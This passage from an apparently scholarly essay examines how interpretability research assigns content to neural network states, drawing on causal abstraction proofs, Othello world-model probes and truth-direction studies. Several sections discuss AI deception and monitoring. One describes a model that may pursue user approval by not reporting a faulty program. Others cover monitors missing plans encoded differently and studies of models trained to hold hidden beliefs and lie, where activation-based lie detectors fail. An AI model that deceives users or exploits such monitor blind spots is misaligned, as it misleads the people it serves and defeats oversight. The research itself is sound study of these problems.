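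| Inherited reference | Texas, if activating the features counts as using the word | Where the model's words came from, and perhaps whether it has the right intentions |

People who disagree about these entries could agree about every weight, activation and intervention result, and much of their disagreement would survive even if they also agreed about the training data and the world. An interpretivist and a follower of Fodor could both know that the model answers questions about Texas well and that all its information came through words. The interpretivist thinks the model's internal state is about Texas because the answers are good, while the follower of Fodor thinks it is about a word because the information came through words. Neither would learn anything relevant from repeating the swap with more states, because both already expect it to work.

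The theories disagree less about which state the model is representing. The Texas features are associated with Austin and the California features with Sacramento, whether the features represent a place, a name or a step. So a researcher can be fairly confident that the model is representing Texas rather than California without knowing whether it is representing the state or the word "Texas", and that is enough for a question about state capitals.

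The researcher may need more when the state is a goal. Suppose she finds features that seem to represent *the user is satisfied*, and the model acts to activate them. All the model's information about satisfaction comes from what users type, and if developers trained it on users' ratings, training rewarded high ratings. The features might represent satisfaction, messages that express satisfaction, or a good score. The theories will disagree much as they do over Texas, but here the possible goals lead to different behaviour. A user can write "thanks, that's perfect" about a program that doesn't work, and the researcher can test whether the model then tells the user about the fault.

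## Proofs that one network fits many descriptions

To apply a theory of content to a network, someone first has to decide what the network's internal states are. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that knowing every weight and activation isn't the same as understanding the network. Researchers therefore look for a simpler algorithm that the network is running and treat its steps as the states that might have content. In the Dallas experiment, the steps were Dallas, Texas and Austin. If the same network could equally well be running a different algorithm, the theory would apply to different states.

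### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have worried for decades that computational descriptions fit physical systems far too easily. Searle claimed in 1992 that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same structure as the program.

Hilary Putnam had already given a proof of a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A simple machine might alternate between two states, A and B, going through A, B, A, B, A, B, A over seven steps. A rock changes slightly all the time and is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we divide a few minutes of its history into seven intervals, and call its physical states in the first, third, fifth and seventh intervals "A" and its states in the others "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. The same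 method works for longer sequences and more complicated machines, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every machine with a finite number of states.

The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. On this view, science describes the pattern of relations among things but not what the things or the relations are. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like. For example, we can pair five stones with the five members of a family, and call one stone "above" another whenever the first stone's person is a parent of the second's. The stones then have the structure of the family tree. So saying only that some relation gives the stones this structure tells us nothing about them except how many there are. Russell admitted in a letter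 that Newman was right.

Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a mapping from a physical object to a program must respect causes and counterfactuals. A program has rules for what happens on every possible input, but Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also required that each part of a program's state, such as the contents of one memory register, correspond to a separate part of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the program says. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, find this reply compelling but say it leaves open which mappings to allow.

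### Intervening and translating

They make the requirement precise with the theory of causal abstraction. A *causal model* is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the activations of its neurons, and an algorithm is usually a much smaller one. To compare them, a researcher needs a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

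τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*)).

The researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and then translate the result, or she can translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both methods must give the same outcome.

One of their examples is a small network with hand-set weights. Two of its neurons each receive the numbers x₁ and x₂. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both outputs are zero if the numbers match, and otherwise exactly one is positive. A researcher can therefore translate the pair of neurons into a single variable, "the numbers match", which is true whenever the two activations are equal. Setting both neurons to zero then counts as making this variable true, and the network should behave as the algorithm does when its variable is set to true.

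Training rarely produces networks this tidy, because it tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore often relabel the activations before sorting them into groups. The relabelling must be reversible so that it loses no information, just as a surveyor can rotate her grid by 30 degrees and still describe the same positions. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of a network that compared pairs of objects found no groups of neurons that matched the expected algorithm, but that rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal a match.

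### Two circuits that compare pairs

That network had learned a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but studies have not found that other primates or pigeons can.

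The simplest version has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that both give the right answer for all sixteen combinations. They use the XNOR function, which gives 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ.

The first circuit has two inner variables. B₁ indicates whether A₁ and A₂ match, and B₂ indicates whether A₃ and A₄ match. The output C indicates whether B₁ and B₂ match. The second circuit's inner variables are D₁ and D₂. D₁ also indicates whether A₁ and A₂ match, but D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies it. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the two circuits run as follows.

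| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First inner variable | B₁ = 0, because 1 and 0 differ | D₁ = 0, because 1 and 0 differ |
| Second inner variable | B₂ = 1, because 1 and 1 match | D₂ = 0, because one pair matches and the other doesn't |
| Output | C = 0, because B₁ and B₂ differ | C = 0, copied from D₂ |

To turn the second circuit into the first, keep D₁ and replace D₂ with XNOR(D₁, D₂). Here D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so the new value is 1, which is the value of B₂. This works for every input because we can work out whether the second pair matches if we know whether the first pair matches and whether the two pairs are alike. The relabelling is reversible, because applying XNOR with D₁ again brings back D₂.

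Whether interventions can distinguish the circuits depends on what counts as a single intervention. In the first circuit, forcing B₁ to be 1 on this input makes it match B₂, so the output changes to 1. In the second, forcing D₁ to be 1 changes nothing else, because C copies D₂ and D₂ doesn't depend on D₁. Under the relabelling, though, setting B₁ to 1 corresponds to both setting D₁ to 1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that checks only whether A₃ and A₄ match. D₂ is then 1, so the output is 1, just as in the first circuit. If a researcher may count these two changes as a single intervention, the second circuit runs the first circuit's algorithm.

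Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will feel strongly that it doesn't. The answer matters for content, because the first circuit has a component that indicates whether the second pair matches, and the second circuit has no such component. Someone can work out the same fact from D₁ and D₂, but nothing in the second circuit combines them.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

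Rival descriptions can also arise without relabelling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found tens of thousands of them in a single tiny network, using only ordinary groups of neurons. They trained the network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could search its parts exhaustively.

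Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways. Some first look for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do. When Méloux and colleagues tried both methods, the first produced 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. For the second, they tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. Together, the two methods produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of which conflict with one another.

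The numbers get so large because choices about how to interpret individual neurons multiply across a circuit. One neuron in another of their networks, for example, receives signals from two earlier neurons. On one reading, the first signal is on unless both inputs are 1, and the second is on only if neither input is 1, so the second is never on while the first is off. The neuron might be computing whether at least one signal is on, or it might just be copying the first signal, since the two differ only in the case that never occurs. Researchers also have to choose the cutoff between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. With a higher cutoff, the same neuron computes whether the first signal is on and the second is off.

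An intervention could exclude some of these readings by forcing the two signals into the combination that never occurs on real inputs. The test for interpreting circuits didn't do this, because it used only activations that real inputs produce. But the other method used interventions, and more than one algorithm still fit the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one successful match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers, but using more than four functions did not clearly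 reduce them further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation, or the one with the fewest components, did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also ask why an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it needs one more neuron. They suggest, but did not test, a stricter standard under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

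All of this evidence comes from very simple tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Testing explanations against a language model's responses to millions of prompts would rule out far more of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think someone needs to show why it would.

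### An algorithm in an untrained network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. Suppose that a researcher may relabel each layer of a network in any reversible way, however complicated. Then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that the network meets certain conditions:

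- Its possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if the list is endless. Finite strings of text meet this condition.
- No layer loses any information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every possible output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
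- The network gives the right answer for every input.

These conditions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training starts, if we ignore rounding in real computers. They say that the third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which set part of the network to a value it could take on some input or after other interventions of the same kind.

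In the proof, a layer keeps all the information about the input, so every input has its own point in the space of activations. A complicated enough relabelling can sort these points by the value of any chosen variable. Because every output can still be reached, the relabelling can also send each altered state to a point from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires. The relabelling is built with full knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. It covers every input and every permitted intervention, so it meets the demand for causes and counterfactuals that Putnam's labels failed to meet because they covered only the states a rock had actually been in.

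A proof that a relabelling exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find relabellings by training. In one experiment, they used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" comes next, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested records in its one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

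To test a match, they ran the model on one sentence, copied part of its relabelled activations into a run on another sentence, and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. The proportion of successes is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. They used small Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned to complete the sentences correctly, but with a powerful enough relabelling, the accuracy reached 100 per cent even for untrained models with random weights.

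A model with random weights can't identify who received the mango, so it is very unlikely to have been running an algorithm for doing so. The algorithm must have come from the relabelling, which the researchers had trained to produce the right changes in the output using activations that preserved the whole sentence. This result also goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that already solve the task.

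Restricting the relabelling to rotations and reflections, which are linear, gave more believable results. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy then followed the model's own ability fairly closely and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training.

Powerful relabellings also removed differences that had looked informative. On the task of comparing pairs, linear maps found the expected variables in the early layers of a small trained network but did much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer used those variables there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80 per cent even in networks with random weights. However, for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough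 for it.

### Which maps to allow

If researchers allow every map, they learn almost nothing about how the network works from a perfect match. They can allow only linear maps instead, but then they rely on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and they will miss anything stored in another way.

There is some evidence for the linear assumption. Studies of tasks such as arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall have found variables using linear maps, and Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear storage would also make sense because the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract. But searches that use only linear maps would miss variables that such maps can't find. And small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols have stored it non-linearly, using an activation's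 direction for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear assumption, but that they can't give a precise argument for it.

Allowing only linear maps would solve the problem of the two circuits. B₂ is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, and no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ does this. But this restriction wouldn't help with the XOR networks, where explanations based on ordinary groups of neurons already conflicted.

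Researchers also can't easily justify a restriction just by saying that they want to control the network. In principle, a complicated relabelling gives perfect control, because it specifies what to change in the network to get any effect that the algorithm predicts. To reject such a relabelling, researchers must appeal to something else, such as Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others.

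Preferring simpler algorithms lets a researcher describe a network as making a mistake. Suppose a network follows the first circuit's algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, but, as with Smith's forgotten carrying, the wrong answer then no longer counts as a mistake. To say that the network mistook one face for another, a researcher has to choose the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues think this can be reasonable because simpler algorithms may predict better. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions. If so, simplicity is a clue to what a network has learned, but it can't settle the choice between explanations that are about equally simple.

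### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, but they think most claims of this kind explain very little. Besides explaining the answers a system has already given, researchers usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training, and a good description predicts this.

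Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she is using the first circuit's algorithm, she checks each pair separately and then compares the results. She should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she can tell them apart but still fails the task, her inner state stood at best for sameness among a limited range of things, not for sameness in general. If she is using the second circuit's algorithm, we have less reason to expect her to succeed with arrows, because that algorithm has no separate step for checking the second pair.

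The same test can show that a map is bad. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should have worked with any names. Other evidence is more encouraging. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict how the models would do on variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price falls between two numbers might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

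Testing maps on cases they weren't fitted to is a better basis for choosing between them than simplicity or linearity alone, because the proofs don't guarantee that a map will work on such cases. But researchers have to choose the new cases carefully. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names, so someone who had tested only those would have concluded that the network implemented the algorithm.

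If a description keeps making correct predictions about new kinds of input, that is good evidence that it corresponds to something in the network, even if one objects that the test only shows which description is most useful. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation depends on the goals of the people who want it, and that the right restrictions on maps may vary between tasks and kinds of system. But an answer key made for known inputs would not be expected to keep working on new ones. Correct predictions still can't separate descriptions that agree about every case, like the 112 readings of the network that adds modulo 113.

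### One algorithm in many networks

The reverse problem is that very different networks can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*, and functionalists have usually welcomed it because it allows creatures with different kinds of brain to share the same thoughts. But it also means that an interpretability researcher who finds a state in one network can't infer from that where to look for it in another. A monitor that detects a plan from one pattern of activation could miss the same plan when a different pattern carries it.

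In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. If neither network resembles its own variants more closely than it resembles the other network, the two probably share an interpretation. They measure resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's.

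They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates. They turned these into networks and made 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures. Networks running the same program scored high on a scale from 0 to 1. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

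They also applied the method to sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models handle these sentences with one circuit and GPT-2 models with another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what she learns to one with 2.8 billion.

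This is good evidence that researchers can recognise a shared algorithm despite large differences between networks. But it doesn't avoid the dilemma about maps, because the measure of resemblance is linear and the definition depends on which maps count. Sun and Toneva note that if every map counts, networks that solve the same task can all implement the same interpretations, so saying that two of them share an interpretation is uninformative.

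### From algorithms to contents

Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction can't identify a network's algorithm unless researchers limit the maps that match the network's states to the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks and found that even strict limits leave many candidate algorithms. Neither result shows what any state represents.

To conclude that content is indeterminate, we would also have to assume that a state's content depends only on its place in an algorithm and that every algorithm with a suitable map counts. Geiger and colleagues warn that permissive maps can lead to too many claims about representation, but most theories of content let us reject at least one of these assumptions. On a teleological theory, for example, the states of a network with random weights have no content, however well a map fits them to an algorithm, because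 no training has given them a function. A theory based only on information would help less, because the early layers of such a network can carry all the information in the sentence about the mango. The theory would also have to require that the network use this information.

Even if researchers found a single best algorithm, they would still need to show what its variables represent. Geiger and colleagues say that B₂ can represent that two faces have the same expression, because it carries information about this, the circuit uses that information, and B₂ can be wrong. But they assume from the start that A₃ and A₄ represent facial expressions. If A₃ and A₄ recorded the positions of two switches, the same B₂ would represent that the switches were in the same position.

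A language model's inputs are tokens. If a researcher established that a trained model has a variable for whether the giver is the person named first, she would still need a theory of content to determine whether that variable represents who gave away the mango or only the order of two names in a text.

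## Experiments that test what an internal state represents

When a model completes the sentence about the mango, one of its internal states might track who gave the mango away, or only which of the two names the text repeats. A researcher can find out by changing "Kristi gave it to" to "Kristi was given it by". The text still repeats Kristi's name, but Juana is now the giver. If the state stays the same, it was tracking the repeated name. If it changes to the value it has when Juana gives something away, it is more likely to be tracking the giver. Experiments like this can distinguish between two possible contents when the two differ on some input and the network responds to the difference.

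### Three conditions and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. She divides a network at one of its layers. Everything before that layer turns an input into an activation, and everything after it turns the activation into an output. The activations at that layer represent a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if they meet three conditions:

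- They carry information about the property.
- The network uses this information to do its task.
- An activation can misrepresent the property.

Harding doesn't offer these as a complete theory of content. She chose them because many philosophers already accept some version of them.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe on some sentences and tries it on others. The probe's average error, or loss L, gives a lower limit on the information that the activations h carry about the property Z:

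I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A powerful probe may succeed only because it has memorised the answers. Harding recommends Hewitt and Liang's check, which is to shuffle the labels and train the same kind of probe again. If the new probe can learn the shuffled labels too, the first probe's success is weaker evidence. When a probe fails, either the information is missing or the probe is too weak to find it.

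To test whether the network uses information about grammatical number, the researcher edits the activation so that probes become less certain about number but make the same predictions as before about everything else. If the network uses this information, it should then get worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs. Suppose it is completing "the man with the children" and gives 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If the edit changes this to 50 per cent each, the network was using the information about number. If the edit changes the prediction to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the network may do worse at its task, but it still gets the number right, so the edit must have disturbed something else, such as information about tense.

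Harding illustrates the test for misrepresentation with an invented example in which the language model BERT mistakenly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb, so she edits the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, her explanation passes the test. If nothing improves, the mistake probably had another cause. She can also edit the activation for a singular subject until probes classify it as plural, and check whether the network then wrongly chooses "are".

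Yetman objects that the third condition is unnecessary, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It may still be the most useful of the three tests. An edit is much less likely to repair a particular mistake by accident than to make a network perform worse, since almost any kind of damage can do that.

Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task, so a state could represent number for one task and not for another. Harding chose this deliberately so that she could test claims about linguistic properties without first settling whether a language model's states can be about anything outside language. Some disputes about representation may also stem from different uses of the word. Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that researchers in several fields apply it at three levels: to states that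 carry information, to states that carry it in a usable form, and to states that something uses.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board game Othello provides a clearer test than language because researchers know the complete state of the game. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, such as C5 or E6, and did not describe the board or the colours of the discs.

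After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the possible games, and trained another network on the rest. This second network made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, even on sequences it had never seen.

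They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were still wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but slightly more powerful probes, with two layers, had an error of only 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the two-layer probes had an error of about 26 per cent, so training the network had made a large difference.

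To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in the activations without changing the list of moves. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output changed, for example from a white disc at E6 to a black one. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information and could restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

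These results come close to meeting all of Harding's conditions. The edited activation misrepresents the game, and the network predicts moves accordingly. The low number of errors also suggests that the edits did little damage to information about other squares, since such damage would often have changed which moves the network treated as legal.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same network. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The best of these probes was 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent.

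"Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. But no weighted sum of "mine" and whose turn it is gives "black", just as no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ showed whether the two were equal. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes could compute the conversion, so they correctly showed that the activations contained the state of the board, but they made it look as if the network stored it in a complicated form.

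Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding a fixed direction to the activations for each change. When they changed a disc's colour this way, the predictions contained 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated edits. That difference is too small to show whether the direction means "black" or "mine". Their use of the same direction for both players is better evidence. On White's turn, adding a direction that means "mine" should make the network predict moves as if White had gained a disc, whereas adding one that means "black" should make it predict moves as if Black had. They also found that some attention heads, components that carry information from earlier moves, use only one player's moves and so alternate between odd and even positions in the list.

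The choice between "mine" and "black" still relies on the assumption that one direction should keep the same meaning throughout a game. That is reasonable here, but Nanda and colleagues warn that which interpretation seems natural may depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It could be a complicated representation of distance or a simple representation of distance squared. Newton's law of gravity uses the square, so the second might suit a network better.

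The experiment also doesn't settle whether the network tracks which player is about to move or only whether the move number is odd or even. Nanda and colleagues label Black's discs "mine" on odd-numbered moves and White's discs "mine" on even-numbered ones. When a player has no legal move and must miss a turn, the numbering no longer matches the player about to move. Testing the network on games with a missed turn could show which of the two it tracks.

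Other rival readings would fit any number of games. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either diagonal. So every legal game stays legal if we read each token as the square opposite it through the centre of the board, with C5 read as F4, for example. The two reflections also keep every game legal, which makes four readings including the usual one. As with the network that adds modulo 113, no activation or edit is evidence for one reading over the others.

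### The board or the legal moves

Later researchers found similar codes in other networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear representations of the board even in networks with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They reported matching the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

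But a network could use something other than the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without editing. The network therefore seems to have several ways of computing the same answer, like the model in the Dallas experiment.

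Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested more directly whether networks treat the board as the state of the game. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample of games with these labels, and then examined its predictions for other games. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that organises games by board should give both the same label. It should also often give different labels to different boards. They repeated this with many random sets of labels to see which games a network tends to group together.

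Vafa and colleagues found that the networks had only a weak tendency to group games by board and a stronger tendency to group them by which moves were legal next. The two are easy to confuse because the board determines the legal moves, but they can be separated because different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues also point out that when a probe can read several such states from a network, the probe alone can't show which of them the network is using.

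This result is consistent with the earlier editing experiments. Those showed that a network uses information about individual discs to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what networks rely on when they learn a new task. On Harding's account, a state can represent the board for the first task but not for the second. Anyone predicting how a system will behave after further training should therefore not assume that it will keep using a representation found earlier.

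The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues, which found that a network trained on championship games could accept a next move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. That network also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way.

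### Truth and the word "not"

Researchers have also looked for a direction in a language model's activations that shows whether the model represents a sentence as true. Such a direction would let them compare the model's output with what it represents as true. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published an early method that doesn't need labelled sentences. It trains a probe to give confident answers and to assign a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. Other researchers trained probes on sentences they had labelled true or false.

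Levinstein and Herrmann objected that these early probes failed to generalise even in simple ways. A probe that had learned to separate true from false statements could fail on the same statements with "not" added. A probe for popular opinion would also satisfy Burns's requirement just as well as a probe for truth, because if most people believe a sentence, most people reject its negation.

A later method by Lennart Bürger suggests why negation causes trouble. It treats the activation for a sentence as a sum:

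a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for sentences with that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G marks truth in general, while t_P marks truth with a sign that flips for negated sentences. The activations for true and false sentences therefore differ by 2(t_G + t_P) if the sentences are ordinary, but by 2(t_G − t_P) if they are negated.

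A researcher who trains a probe only on ordinary sentences may end up with the direction t_G + t_P. When she applies it to negated sentences, the gap between true and false ones is

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If the two directions have the same length, the gap is zero and the probe performs no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies the negated sentences. If the training set includes both affirmative and negated sentences, a researcher can separate the two directions and keep t_G.

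*Social Priors* (2026) used this method on the language model Qwen3-32B. The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original model and kept it fixed. They then trained versions of the model, each to accept one of four descriptions of the world and reject the other three. If the direction tracks what a version accepts, negating claims should lower the reading for claims from the world it accepts and raise the reading for claims from the other three. This happened in all 12 cases they could test. If the probe responded only to familiar topics or words, its readings would not have reversed, because the negated claims use nearly the same words.

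The result doesn't show that the direction tracks belief, since training a model to accept a claim also makes the claim more likely as text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes in general may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Falsehoods that many people write could again help to separate belief from likelihood.

Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four standards for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). *Accuracy* requires the supposed beliefs to be mostly true on subjects the model should know about. *Coherence* requires them to fit together logically, so that the model doesn't accept both a sentence and its negation. *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects. *Use* requires the beliefs to affect what the model does, so that making them less accurate makes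 its answers worse.

Accuracy and use resemble Harding's first two conditions, but coherence and uniformity have no equivalent in her account. Beliefs stand in logical relations to one another, unlike the grammatical numbers of nouns. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats Harding's third condition as redundant, presumably because a belief that can be false can already misrepresent. By these standards, the reversals in *Social Priors* are good evidence of coherence under negation, but they don't establish use, because reading an activation doesn't show what depends on it.

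### Characters and hidden beliefs

Role-play makes it harder to say what a truth probe should detect. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may claim that the Moon landings were fake, which is false but is what the character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-checked answers from three models playing characters like this. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same instructions. That comparison is a strict test because a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model is playing a role.

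*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares statements that people in some historical period believed with statements that were false by the standards of the same period. It finds a direction that separates the two groups and is almost at right angles to the direction for truth, so an activation can move along one with little movement along the other. A model therefore seems able to register that a claim fits a period's beliefs without treating it as true, which is at least similar to supposing something without believing it. But the directions alone don't show what the model does with either kind of information.

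To test whether a probe detects lies, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to have such hidden beliefs. It verified the beliefs by reading the models' *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before answering, and by checking that the beliefs affected the models' behavior on tasks outside the training set. It compared four detectors: two probes on activations, one detector that used the probabilities a model gave to its possible answers, and a judge that read the chain of thought.

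Cooney also tested the detectors on 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had been led to lie by prompts. All four detectors worked better on these lies when the models were more capable. But on the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the detectors that used activations or probabilities did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers, where guessing would score 0.5. This was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought.

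This may be because the probes had learned to detect signs of a prompt to lie, which were missing in the trained models. Either way, a probe can do well on thousands of lies without detecting a conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

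Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* can find candidates without labels. It is a second network, similar to the transcoder in the Dallas experiment, that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large collection:

activation ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …, with most of the weights w equal to zero.

Researchers name these directions the same way they name the Dallas features. The directions often look like concepts, but adding them together doesn't record any order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" could both activate directions for dogs, men and biting. Something else in the activation must record who bit whom, and a list of active concepts doesn't show what it is, as with *kill* and *humans*.

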